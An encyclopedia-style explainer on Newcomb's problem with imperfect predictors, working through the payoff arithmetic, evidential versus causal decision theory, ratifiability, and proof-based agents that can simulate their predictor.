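# Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor that models the agent

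## The problem and three kinds of imperfect predictor

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about rational choice. An agent faces two boxes, one transparent and one opaque, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. The transparent box holds a small sum. Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice. If it predicts that the agent will take only the opaque box, it puts a large sum inside. If it predicts that the agent will take both, it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent knows all of this except the forecast. Philosophers call taking only the opaque box one-boxing, and taking both two-boxing.

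The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. In Nozick's version, the transparent box holds $1,000 and the opaque box may hold $1,000,000. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, still finds no consensus on the problem.

Most authors make the predictor good but not perfect. It might err at random, or it might err exactly when the agent acts out of character. This difference determines whether an agent that learns from experience will keep one-boxing or gradually switch to taking both boxes and end up poorer.

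### Two arguments about the same boxes

Small sums are easier to work with than Nozick's. Let the transparent box hold $1, and let the predictor put $10 in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing. Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, use these amounts, which give four possible payoffs:

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
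|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $10 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $11 | $1 |

The argument for two-boxing is that it pays $1 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. If the box is full, two-boxing pays $11 and one-boxing $10. If it is empty, two-boxing pays $1 and one-boxing nothing. The choice cannot change what is already in the box, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing. The argument for one-boxing relies on the predictor's record. Agents who one-box mostly get $10 and agents who two-box mostly get $1, so one-boxing has the higher expected payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents the problem as a conflict between two standard principles, dominance and the maximization of expected utility.

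Each argument rests on a general theory. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should choose the act with the best expected outcome conditional on that act, which counts as evidence about the forecast and anything else. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects and disregard whatever the act merely indicates. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the contrast in statistical notation. An EDT agent maximizes E(U | A = a), the average payoff among agents who in fact take act a. A CDT agent maximizes E(U(a)), the average payoff if an outside intervention made agents take act a. The two averages can differ when a common factor influences both the act and the payoff, and in Newcomb's problem that factor is whatever the predictor looked at.

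Suppose the agent thinks the opaque box is full with probability q. According to CDT, the choice does not change q, so one-boxing is worth 10q dollars and two-boxing is worth 10q + 1. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing, which is worth $1 more whatever q is, and the predictor's accuracy does not affect this recommendation.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

For EDT the accuracy is everything. Let R be the probability that the forecast matches the act, and take it to be the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. A one-boxer then finds the opaque box full with probability R, and a two-boxer finds it full with probability 1 − R. The expected payoffs are

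one-boxing: 10R

two-boxing: 1 + 10(1 − R)

At R = 0.9 these come to $9 and $2. More generally, with a small prize K and a large prize M, an EDT agent one-boxes when RM > K + (1 − R)M. Collecting the terms in R gives 2RM > M + K, or

R > 1/2 + K/(2M).

The threshold is 0.55 in the running example and 0.5005 with Nozick's sums, which is barely better than a coin toss. Nozick presumed that everyone would two-box at an accuracy of 0.6. Above the threshold, the advantage of one-boxing grows steadily with accuracy. For a predictor that is right 80% of the time, Di Lavore and colleagues calculate $8 for one-boxing and $3 for two-boxing. The difference is $5, compared with $9 for a perfect predictor.

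Equal accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers is only a simplifying assumption. Sjölander shows more generally that EDT recommends one-boxing when the predictor forecasts two-boxing more often for two-boxers than for one-boxers, by a margin of more than K/M, which is 0.1 here. Suppose a predictor forecasts two-boxing for 95% of two-boxers and 80% of one-boxers. It is wrong about most one-boxers, but the margin is 0.15, so one-boxing still averages $2 against $1.50 for two-boxing.

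Defenders of CDT accept this arithmetic but deny that it settles the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they see Newcomb's problem as an unusual case that rewards irrationality. They can grant that a rational person should cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives, while holding that two-boxing is still the rational act once the boxes are in place. This reply values an act separately from being the sort of agent who performs it, and the two values can differ widely when the predictor is fallible.

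### What the predictor tracks

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each act in each situation. Newcomb's problem has only one situation, so an agent's policy is a single number p, the probability that it one-boxes. Two predictors with the same stated accuracy may differ in whether they track the act itself or only p.

In Neal's example, half of the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can always tell the two groups apart, but it cannot predict the outcome of any individual draw. It forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for everyone in the second, so it correctly predicts 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. To an outside observer, R is 0.8. But a participant who knows that her own probability of one-boxing is 0.8 can deduce that the opaque box is full. In the running example, she is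 choosing between $10 and $11, so even EDT favors two-boxing. Her knowledge of her own policy screens off the act from the forecast, meaning that the act gives her no further evidence about the forecast. The threshold formula applies only if R is still the right probability given everything the agent knows, including what she knows about herself.

It helps, then, to separate three kinds of imperfect predictor.

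A fixed-accuracy predictor is right about the agent's act with probability R, however the act came about. Even if the agent decides by tossing a coin at the last moment, the predictor is still right with probability R. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), point out that most versions of the problem assume such a predictor and an agent that cannot randomise unpredictably. The problem then reduces to an ordinary decision process in which each act has its own odds of reward. If R is 0.9, one-boxing pays $10 nine times in ten and otherwise nothing. Two-boxing pays $11 one time in ten and otherwise $1. An agent can learn these odds by trying both acts, as it would with two slot machines.

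A policy-reading predictor knows p but not which act the agent will draw. Bell and colleagues consider this the more realistic assumption for AI systems, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, while someone who has its source code may be able to predict the distribution it draws from. Noise can make such a predictor less reliable. In Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a predictor of accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). With α = 1 that is simply p, and with α = 0.5 it is a coin toss. In the running example, a policy p earns on average

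10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

The expected payoff rises with p at a rate of 20α − 11, so the best policy is always to one-box when α is above 0.55 and always to two-box when it is below. This is also the EDT threshold for a fixed-accuracy predictor, because an agent that always makes the same choice has a p of 1 or 0, and the two predictors behave identically for such an agent. At an accuracy of 0.9, a constant one-boxer earns $9 on average against either predictor, and a constant two-boxer earns $2.

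An equal-power predictor can forecast the agent's act only as well as the agent itself can. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a 2017 forum post, describes such a predictor. The agent reasons with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns improving probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own output, and the predictor has the same beliefs. Equal power does not imply a particular level of accuracy, and such a predictor may not know p. For example, a program might be certain to one-box once its calculation finishes, so that p is 1, while halfway through the calculation both it and its predictor put the chance at 0.7. With long experience, an agent may come to judge its own tendencies correctly, and an equal-power predictor then makes much the same forecasts as a noiseless policy-reader.

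### One surprising act

Consider an agent that one-boxes in 99 rounds out of 100 and two-boxes in the remaining one, at a moment that neither it nor any reasoner of its own ability could pick out beforehand. Learning agents often do this deliberately. They explore, which means that they take acts now and then, with a small total probability ε, to find out what those acts lead to. Suppose that the agent also knows its own odds, and that the equal-power predictor fills the box with the probability it assigns to one-boxing. The averages are then:

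| Predictor | Chance of a full box when the agent one-boxes | Chance of a full box when it two-boxes by surprise | Average from one-boxing | Average from the surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-accuracy, R = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | $9.00 | $2.00 |
| Policy-reading, α = 0.9 | 0.892 | 0.892 | $8.92 | $9.92 |
| Policy-reading, α = 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | $9.90 | $10.90 |
| Equal-power | 0.99 | 0.99 | $9.90 | $10.90 |

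The surprise costs the agent $7 against the fixed-accuracy predictor, the only one whose forecast shifts with it. Against the other predictors the agent gains $1, because they forecast from its usual behavior and the box is as likely to be full as in any other round. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* makes the same argument for the equal-power case. The predictor cannot tell whether the agent is about to explore, so exploring does not change the forecast, which is a constant the agent already has access to. The rule for filling the box matters little. If the predictor filled it whenever one-boxing was more likely than not, the agent would get $10 for its usual act and $11 for the surprise.

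Against a noiseless policy-reader, an agent that two-boxes in 99 rounds out of 100 gets $1.10 on average when it two-boxes and $0.10 when it one-boxes. Two-boxing pays $1 more on average at every value of p, the agent's probability of one-boxing. But the average over all rounds is 1 + 9p dollars, which is $9.91 for an agent that one-boxes in 99 rounds out of 100 and $1.09 for one that two-boxes that often. Bell and colleagues take this to be the key feature of their version of the problem, in which two-boxing has the higher reward at any fixed policy although the best policy is to always one-box.

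A 1% chance of two-boxing lowers the forecast in every round, which costs the agent ten cents a round whether it one-boxes or two-boxes. An agent that compares the average returns of the two acts will count the extra dollar from two-boxing but not the ten cents, because that loss reduces both averages equally.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a surprise act pays. Against the agent that one-boxes 99% of the time, the noiseless policy-reader's forecast matches the act in about 98% of rounds (0.99² + 0.01²), compared with 90% for the fixed-accuracy predictor. But it correctly forecasts 99% of the one-boxing rounds and only 1% of the two-boxing rounds. Someone who put 0.98 into the threshold formula would therefore wrongly conclude that surprise two-boxing earns less than one-boxing. If the predictor has enough computing power to work out when the agent's pseudo-random exploration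 will trigger, its forecast will match the surprise act too, and the agent's experiments will then favor one-boxing.

Published results often differ because they assume different kinds of predictor or let the agent choose different things. Di Lavore and colleagues favor one-boxing at 80% accuracy because their forecast is tied to the act. Aryal and colleagues also get one-boxing, from a predictor that reads the policy, but their agent compares whole policies and so takes the ten cents into account. Bell and colleagues study learners that compare acts, and show that these cannot settle on one-boxing if they keep exploring and their estimates become accurate. These results are compatible. Against a predictor that fills the box with probability p, EDT can recommend either answer, depending on what the agent is choosing. It recommends p = 1 if the agent is choosing p, as Neal notes of a version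 due to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, but two-boxing if the agent already knows its p and is choosing an act.

Against some policy-readers, the agent does best by randomizing between one-boxing and two-boxing. Sjölander allows the chance of a two-boxing forecast to be any function of the agent's probability of two-boxing, and finds that the best probability can lie between 0 and 1, at a point where the function's slope is K/M. Suppose the predictor draws two sample acts from the agent's policy and leaves the box empty only if both are two-boxing. In the running example, the agent then does best by two-boxing 5% of the time, which earns $10.025 on average, slightly more than the $10 that a constant one-boxer gets.

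## 1969 to the 1980s: how accurate the predictor must be, and what the agent knows about itself

In Nozick's 1969 paper, the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor, which has forecast many choices and, as far as the agent knows, has never been wrong. Nozick thought it "crucial that the predictor is almost certain to be correct".

Expected payoffs do not support Nozick's presumption that everyone would two-box at an accuracy of 0.6. With his amounts of money, one-boxing is then worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000, so anyone who one-boxes on evidential grounds still has strong reason to do so. Neal thinks that Nozick misjudged people and that many would still one-box at 0.6, though both men were guessing. Later authors mostly chose predictors with an accuracy well below 100%. Neal lists Frank Arntzenius, Arif Ahmed and Dmitri Gallow, who each use 90%, and a paper by Ahmed and Huw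 Price that uses 95%. Ahmed and Price defend one-boxing because it has the better average return, and Neal observes that their argument would apply equally at 51%.

If people do change their minds at some predictor accuracy between 0.6 and near certainty, something besides the average return must be affecting their choice. One possibility is that they think the average may not apply to them.

### What a track record leaves open

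Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975 that a predictor's average accuracy doesn't determine how much one-boxers get. Suppose 1,000 people play with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one, and 950 of them two-box. A predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everyone is right 95% of the time, but it leaves every opaque box empty, so the 50 one-boxers get nothing and the two-boxers get $1 each. A predictor that is right about 95% of the people in each group has the same overall accuracy, but one-boxers average $9.50 and two-boxers $1.50. EDT recommends two-boxing against the first predictor and one-boxing against the second. If 99.99% of the players had two-boxed, the constant forecast would have met even Nozick's standard of accuracy.

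Levi concluded that the problem has no determinate solution as usually stated. Neal answers by stipulating that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, so that R measures the predictor's skill and doesn't depend on the mix of players. This repairs the definition but doesn't help an agent that has to estimate the accuracy from experience. Such an agent needs a record of both acts, and one that always one-boxes has no record of what happens when it two-boxes.

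David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argued in 2011 that the problem is underspecified. One-boxing is best on a reading where the forecast depends statistically on the act, and two-boxing is best on a reading where the two are statistically independent. They held that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. Neal replied that independence removes the problem's defining feature, which is that the predictor has some skill. He added that a forecast can depend statistically on the act without depending on it causally, so a defender of CDT can accept the first reading and still two-box.

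Neal's reply seems right for a whole population of players but is less conclusive for a single agent. In Neal's own example of two groups that randomize, the forecast and the act are independent for a participant who knows her policy. Both of Wolpert and Benford's readings are then true of the same predictor, one for an outside observer and the other for the participant. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey had already based a defense of EDT on this difference around 1980.

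### The tickle defense

In Nozick's story, the common cause of the forecast and the choice is the state in which the predictor finds the agent beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general rule for screening off. If S is a sign of a cause C, and C produces an effect E, then

P(E | C and S) = P(E | C).

In Newcomb's problem C is the state that the predictor examined, S is the act and E is the full box.

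Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates this with an agent who feels a tickle in one finger whenever the opaque box is full. Once the agent has checked for the tickle, its act gives it no further evidence about the box. Real agents feel no such tickle, but Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute, its knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle. He reasoned that any common cause can influence a rational choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, which the agent can know by introspection. Once the agent knows them, the chance of a full box is the same for either act, so EDT recommends two-boxing because it pays $1 more.

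A numerical example shows how much depends on introspection. Suppose half of all agents lean toward one-boxing and half toward two-boxing, and 90% of each group act as they lean. The predictor reads an agent's leaning correctly 95% of the time and predicts that the agent will act on it. Its predictions are then correct 86% of the time.

| What the agent knows about its leaning | Chance of a full box if it one-boxes | Chance if it two-boxes | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
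|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 | 0.14 | $8.60 | $2.40 |
| It leans toward one-boxing | 0.95 | 0.95 | $9.50 | $10.50 |
| It leans toward two-boxing | 0.05 | 0.05 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| It is 80% sure that it leans toward one-boxing | 0.93 | 0.33 | $9.26 | $4.27 |

Under EDT, an agent that knows for certain which way it leans should two-box, whichever way that is. An agent that is only 80% sure should still one-box, because its act is considerable evidence of which way it was leaning. In this example, the agent has to be about 98.6% sure before EDT recommends two-boxing. With Nozick's amounts, where the transparent box holds only a thousandth of the large prize, it has to be about 99.99% sure.

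David Lewis made an objection of this kind. He granted that a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but saw no reason to limit decision theory to such agents. Someone may be moved by things other than beliefs and desires, or may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are before acting. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know its beliefs and desires but not how they produce its choice. If it doubts that it maximizes expected utility, its choice can still surprise it and so give it new evidence. Neal objects instead that Eells assumes all the participants are rational, in which case they would all choose alike and prediction would be trivial.

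Huttegger replies to Lewis that decision theories should be compared in their best versions, each with an agent able to carry it out. That is fair for comparing EDT and CDT, but less helpful for predicting what a given agent will do, because that requires knowing how well the agent knows itself.

### Deliberation that never finishes

Brian Skyrms found a problem that remains even if the agent ends up knowing its own mind perfectly. Eells and Jeffrey had described the agent's state of mind at the end of deliberation without showing that deliberation would lead there. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Howard Sobel, 1986) describes a version of Eells's argument in which the agent works out the value of each act, leans toward one, and then recalculates in light of that leaning. Skyrms modeled this process. Let p be the agent's current probability of one-boxing, and let p rise whenever one-boxing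 has the higher evidential value and fall whenever two-boxing does. Let the difference between the chance of a full box given one-boxing and the chance given two-boxing shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act, since by then it knows its own mind.

In the running example, one-boxing has the higher value whenever the gap exceeds 0.1. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is 3.2p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability that it will one-box. The gap peaks at 0.8 when p = 0.5. An agent that starts there moves toward one-boxing, and the gap shrinks until it reaches 0.1 at p ≈ 0.968, where the two acts have equal value. If p rises further, two-boxing becomes the better act and p falls back, so the agent stays at about 0.968, nearly sure that it will one-box. Only an agent that starts below about 0.032 ends up certain of two-boxing. Since most starting points lead to indecision,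 EDT and CDT still disagree.

Eells answered by giving the agent a sense of urgency that pushes it out of indecision. Huttegger objects that this adds a new attitude to EDT instead of defending it, and he changes a different assumption. In Skyrms's model, the agent stops deliberating as soon as the two acts are worth the same, even though its act is still evidence about the box and it has more to learn. Huttegger lets the agent keep examining itself, so the two conditional chances keep moving toward each other whatever p is. The agent may lean toward one-boxing at first, but it turns toward two-boxing once the gap between the chances is small enough, and it ends up certain that it will two-box.

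This result requires the agent to be able to find out everything relevant about how it chooses. Huttegger accepts that the reconciliation can fail if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. He thinks such an agent is in an awkward position, since it must regard its own choices as partly caused by hidden factors. In this case, EDT can still recommend one-boxing. An equal-power predictor has no such advantage over the agent, so the tickle defense applies better to that predictor than to the superior being in Nozick's story.

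### Ratifiable acts

In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey proposed his own remedy, in which the agent judges each act on the supposition that it has finally decided on that act. He called a decision ratifiable if the chosen act still comes out best on that supposition. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes the definition exact. An act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B, where U(B | A) is the expected utility of B calculated with the probabilities of the states of the world given A.

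With an accuracy of 0.9, the running example gives:

| Act supposed | Chance of a full box | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 0.9 | $9 | $10 |
| Two-boxing | 0.1 | $1 | $2 |

EDT compares the $9 for one-boxing in the top row with the $2 for two-boxing in the bottom row. A test for ratifiability compares only values in the same row, and two-boxing is worth $1 more in both. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable act. The agent chooses the act it would not regret, but gets $2 on average instead of $9. A more accurate predictor would not change which act is ratifiable, because even at R = 1 two-boxing is worth $1 more in each row ($11 against $10, and $1 against $0). Bell and colleagues later found that ratifiability also limits what reinforcement learners can converge on.

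Skyrms proves that self-knowledge can force an agent into this position before it starts to deliberate. If the agent knows that it will maximize expected utility when it acts, and knows which act it will choose whatever it learns before then, it must already be certain that it will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, that act is two-boxing. The agent then gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so the probability of a full box conditional on one-boxing, which EDT needs, is undefined.

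Levi rejected the premise that an agent can assign probabilities to its own acts while deliberating about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce replied that it can, although bets measure such probabilities poorly because betting on one's own act may alter the act. Joyce also doubted that ratifiability rescues EDT, because the reason for wanting ratifiable acts is itself causal. Jeffrey conceded in 2004 that ratifiability does not make EDT agree with CDT in every case.

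One weak point is the step from deciding to acting. Skyrms notes that a Newcomb-like correlation can survive to the end of deliberation if the agent is not quite certain to do what it has decided, and that Jeffrey had reported an example of this from Bas van Fraassen. Suppose the agent has decided to one-box but has a 1% chance of slipping and taking both boxes. A fixed-accuracy predictor with R = 0.9 forecasts slips as accurately as anything else. Given the decision, one-boxing therefore has an expected value of $9 and a slip $2, so one-boxing is ratifiable on Jeffrey's wording. If the predictor can foresee the decision but not the slip, the slip pays $1 more, just as surprise two-boxing does for an agent that explores. Skyrms's definition removes this difference between the two predictors, because it holds the chance of a full box fixed while comparing the two acts.

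### Death in Damascus

Some problems have no ratifiable act. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Death in Damascus*, retell a story in which a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death had expected to find him. In their decision problem based on the story, Death works from an appointment book, and the man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in at the appointed time. The man knows Death is good at predicting where he will be.

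Suppose the book has a 90% chance of being right. If the man assumes he will go to Aleppo, he gives himself a 10% chance of surviving there and a 90% chance of surviving in Damascus. If he assumes he will stay in Damascus, the figures are reversed. Each decision gives him a reason to make the other one whenever the book's accuracy is above 50%.

Tossing a coin can help the man if Death may foresee the toss but not how the coin will land, because the book is then right only half the time. Given that he tosses, his chance of survival is 50% whether he stays, leaves or obeys the coin, so tossing is ratifiable. Skyrms warns against taking this solution for granted, since randomizing may have drawbacks and the predictor may be able to foresee the outcome or penalize the attempt. Nozick had ruled it out for his boxes by having the predictor leave the opaque box empty whenever it foresees that the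 agent will randomize. Neal finds this as arbitrary as a rule against using logarithms.

Without a coin, the agent may have to remain uncertain about what it will do. Skyrms describes a demon that the agent believes to be infallible and that imposes a loss of 50 for one act and 100 for the other if it has foreseen the choice. If the agent knows that it will maximize expected utility, but not how it will break a tie, its beliefs are consistent only if it gives the act with the smaller loss a probability of 2/3. Both acts then have an expected loss of about 33. In Newcomb's problem, no probability makes the two acts equally good, because two-boxing is better by the same amount however likely the box is to be full.

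### "I am an exception"

Self-knowledge also gives a better reason than the payoffs do for wanting a nearly perfect predictor. Neal points out that someone facing a 90% accurate predictor might think the figure holds for most people but not for them, because they have a trait that fewer than one person in ten shares. With a 99.99% accurate predictor, they would have to believe that they belong to a special 0.01%.

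The more accurate the predictor is overall, the stronger the evidence an agent needs that it is an exception. If the predictor is always right about ordinary people and right only half the time about exceptional ones, an overall accuracy of 90% means that one person in five is exceptional. At 99.99%, only one in 5,000 is. In the running example, EDT switches to two-boxing when the accuracy that applies to the agent drops below 0.55, so the agent must be more than 90% sure that it is exceptional. With the 90% predictor, this takes evidence that is more than 36 times as likely in an exceptional person as in an ordinary one. With the 99.99% predictor, the evidence must be about 45,000 times as likely. A headache or a dislike of philosophy might conceivably be strong enough evidence with the 90% predictor, but is very unlikely to be with the 99.99% one.

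An agent that explores has unusually good evidence of this kind, because it may know that it is about to act out of character. If the agent two-boxes by surprise in 1% of rounds, as before, a predictor that is right 99.99% of the time can miss at most one in a hundred of these surprises. Two-boxing by surprise then earns at most $1.10 on average, while one-boxing earns almost $10. A predictor that is right 98% of the time could miss nearly all the surprises, as the noiseless policy-reader does. The predictor's accuracy is enough to guarantee that surprises lose money only if its error rate is below about nine-tenths of the exploration rate. The less the agent explores, the more accurate the predictor must be for the same guarantee.

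## 2011 to 2015: an agent that can compute its predictor's forecast

Knowing the forecast, like self-knowledge, can screen off an agent's act from the forecast. An agent with enough computing power might work out the forecast before choosing. In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which this ability leaves the agent with less money. Decision theorists call it "agent simulates predictor".

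Drescher's predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much computing power the agent has, rather than on a detailed simulation. The agent can run the predictor's whole program, so it knows whether the opaque box is full and would learn nothing more from either act. It therefore takes both boxes for the extra $1. The predictor can follow this reasoning without running the agent, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation of the predictor correctly shows an empty box, and the agent gets $1.

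The predictor makes no mistake here, so making it more accurate would not help the agent. The agent would do better with a decision procedure that one-boxes and that the predictor can recognize as one-boxing.

Drescher posed the puzzle as a challenge to updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai had proposed in 2009. A UDT agent evaluates each possible output of its decision algorithm by what would follow if the algorithm produced that output everywhere it matters. UDT recommends one-boxing when the predictor runs a copy of the algorithm, because the copy gives the same output, but Drescher's predictor doesn't run a copy. He credited Dai and others with finding a similar difficulty earlier in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate.

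### Agents that act on proofs

To analyze the puzzle exactly, researchers used proof-based agents, which act on what they can prove about the payoff of each act. An earlier forum post, *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, had introduced the idea. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a simple algorithm. The agent lists the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff in turn, it looks for a proof that some act leads to it, and it takes the first act for which it finds one. In the running example, it would look for proofs of statements such as

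A = 1 → U = $10,

where A is the agent's output (1 for one-boxing, 2 for two-boxing) and U is its payoff. The agent needs no separate description of where it appears in the world. If the predictor's program depends on the agent's program, a proof can establish the connection.

The arrow is a weak kind of "if", because a statement of this form is true whenever its first half is false. If the agent could prove that it will not one-box, it could also prove that one-boxing pays $10, or $11, or anything else. Soares and Fallenstein show how this misleads the algorithm when it evaluates another program. If that program always outputs "Low", the algorithm may conclude that "Medium" is the best choice, because the program provably never outputs "Medium".

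The algorithm avoids this error when it evaluates itself. If it found a proof that it will not take some act, it could then prove that the act has the best possible payoff, and would take it. The first proof would then be wrong, which cannot happen if the axioms are consistent.

In May 2011, Vladimir Slepnev restated Drescher's puzzle in *Example decision theory problem*. In his version, the agent checks all proofs up to a large length and takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove. The predictor checks only much shorter proofs but has an extra axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent.

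The predictor can then reason as follows. The agent has time to run the predictor's program, so it will find a proof that the opaque box holds some amount X. It will therefore find proofs that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + 1. To one-box, it would have to prove that one-boxing pays at least X + 1, which it could do only if its proof system were inconsistent. The predictor concludes, without working out X, that the agent will two-box, so it leaves the box empty.

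Some readers of Slepnev's post objected that the additional axiom was an unfair advantage. But the agent cannot have a matching axiom about the predictor without making both systems inconsistent. If each system could prove the other consistent, each could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for consistent systems of this strength.

### Stronger axioms against a longer search

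A 2015 forum analysis showed what happens when the agent and predictor swap roles. It uses two standard sets of axioms, Peano Arithmetic (PA) for the whole numbers and ZFC for set theory. ZFC is much stronger, and almost all of mathematics can be carried out in it. ZFC proves that PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves about numbers is true, but PA cannot even prove that ZFC is consistent, assuming it is.

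The same lemma supports both results. Let A be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a proof, of length about log N, that A finishes within N steps. Then ZFC also has a proof of length about log N that

A = 1 if and only if PA proves that A = 1.

If PA proves that A returns 1, then A does return 1, because PA is sound. Conversely, if A returns 1, its run is finite, so writing out every step gives a PA proof that A returns 1. That proof may be enormous, but there is a short proof in ZFC that it exists.

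**A ZFC agent and a PA predictor.** The predictor searches PA proofs of any length for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes. It fills the box if it first finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, and leaves it empty if it first finds a proof that the agent two-boxes or if neither proof exists. The agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N for a proof that some act pays $11, then $10, $1 and $0. If it finds none, it two-boxes.

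For large enough N, the lemma gives the agent a short proof that the forecast will match its act. If ZFC is consistent, the agent then cannot prove that two-boxing pays $11. Because a two-boxer finds the box empty, such a proof would imply that the agent does not two-box. But the agent would two-box if it found the proof, so ZFC would be inconsistent. The same argument rules out a proof that one-boxing pays $11 or that two-boxing pays $10.

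The agent can, however, prove that one-boxing pays $10. If it one-boxes, PA proves that it does, so the predictor finds the proof and fills the box. The agent therefore one-boxes. Because its search is finite, PA can prove the result, so the predictor fills the box and the agent gets $10.

**A PA agent and a ZFC predictor.** The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N, while the agent searches PA proofs of any length. To do this, the agent would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether a search will ever succeed. This time the lemma applies to the predictor, because its search is finite.

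If the box is full, PA can prove this by tracing the predictor's search, so the agent finds a proof that two-boxing pays $11 and takes both boxes. If the box is empty, PA can prove that too. The agent finds no proof of a payoff of $11 or $10, then finds a proof that two-boxing pays $1, and again takes both boxes.

ZFC has short proofs of all these steps, including the consistency of PA, which guarantees that the agent will not find a contradictory proof. The predictor can therefore prove that the agent two-boxes whatever is in the box, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1.

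### Trust and computing power

The ZFC agent knows that the forecast will match its act, so it can treat the full box as a consequence of one-boxing. It does not learn the forecast by running the predictor, which may have to search through proofs far longer than N. The PA agent knows the forecast, but it cannot prove that a different act would have come with a different forecast. It therefore compares the two acts with the contents of the box held fixed, as CDT does, and two-boxing yields $1 more.

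The agents in this comparison differ in both axioms and search power, so the comparison alone does not isolate the effect of trust. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, a 2015 forum post based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gives better evidence. Its ZFC agent has a halting oracle and can search ZFC proofs of any length. The agent still one-boxes and finds the box full, so an unlimited search does not in itself hurt it.

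The predictor in that version needs a still stronger oracle. It uses PA plus every true statement of the form "for every number n, φ(n)", where a finite calculation can check φ(n) for any given n. One such statement is that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. The agent's act depends on which ZFC proofs exist, so a description of the act is a combination of such statements and their negations.

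The lemma also holds for these combinations. If a statement of this form is true, the predictor has it as an axiom. If it is false, some number is a counterexample, and the predictor can disprove the statement by checking that number. ZFC also proves that the enlarged system is sound. When the agent and predictor exchange systems, the agent again two-boxes and finds the box empty.

An agent that trusts the predictor's soundness can still face an empty box if the predictor's search is too short. For example, suppose the predictor searches PA proofs only up to length N, and the agent searches ZFC proofs much longer than any the predictor can examine. The agent can prove that the predictor will never prove anything false. But it can also run the predictor's search to the end, after which it two-boxes because that pays $1 more. The predictor cannot prove that the agent one-boxes, since that would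 be false, so it leaves the box empty.

| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent's act | Opaque box | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to length N | PA proofs of any length | One-boxing | Full | $10 |
| PA proofs of any length | ZFC proofs up to length N | Two-boxing | Empty | $1 |
| ZFC proofs much longer than N | PA proofs up to length N | Two-boxing | Empty | $1 |

The agent in the last row can prove only one half of the lemma. It can prove that a forecast of one-boxing would be correct, but not that one-boxing would lead to that forecast, because the predictor might stop before reaching it. To one-box, a proof-based agent must be able to prove both that the predictor's forecast will be correct and that the predictor will finish computing it. An agent that can compute everything the predictor does usually can't prove the second.

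Giving the predictor more axioms does not always let it finish. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, another forum post, considers an agent that makes several proof searches and adds a consistency axiom after each failure. PA+1 is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. The post shows by counterexample that a predictor can fail to forecast the agent correctly even if it has more of these axioms than the agent has searches. It also describes a decision problem in which the agent earns less than a program that always takes the same act, and suggests using a predictor with an oracle-like supply of true statements instead.

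### Whether the problem is fair

No decision procedure can do well on every problem, because someone can always design a problem that penalizes agents for using that procedure. A problem might, for example, pay only agents that decide by picking the first option in alphabetical order. Defenders of one-boxing usually answer that Newcomb's problem is fair, since the forecast depends on what the agent decides and not on how it decides.

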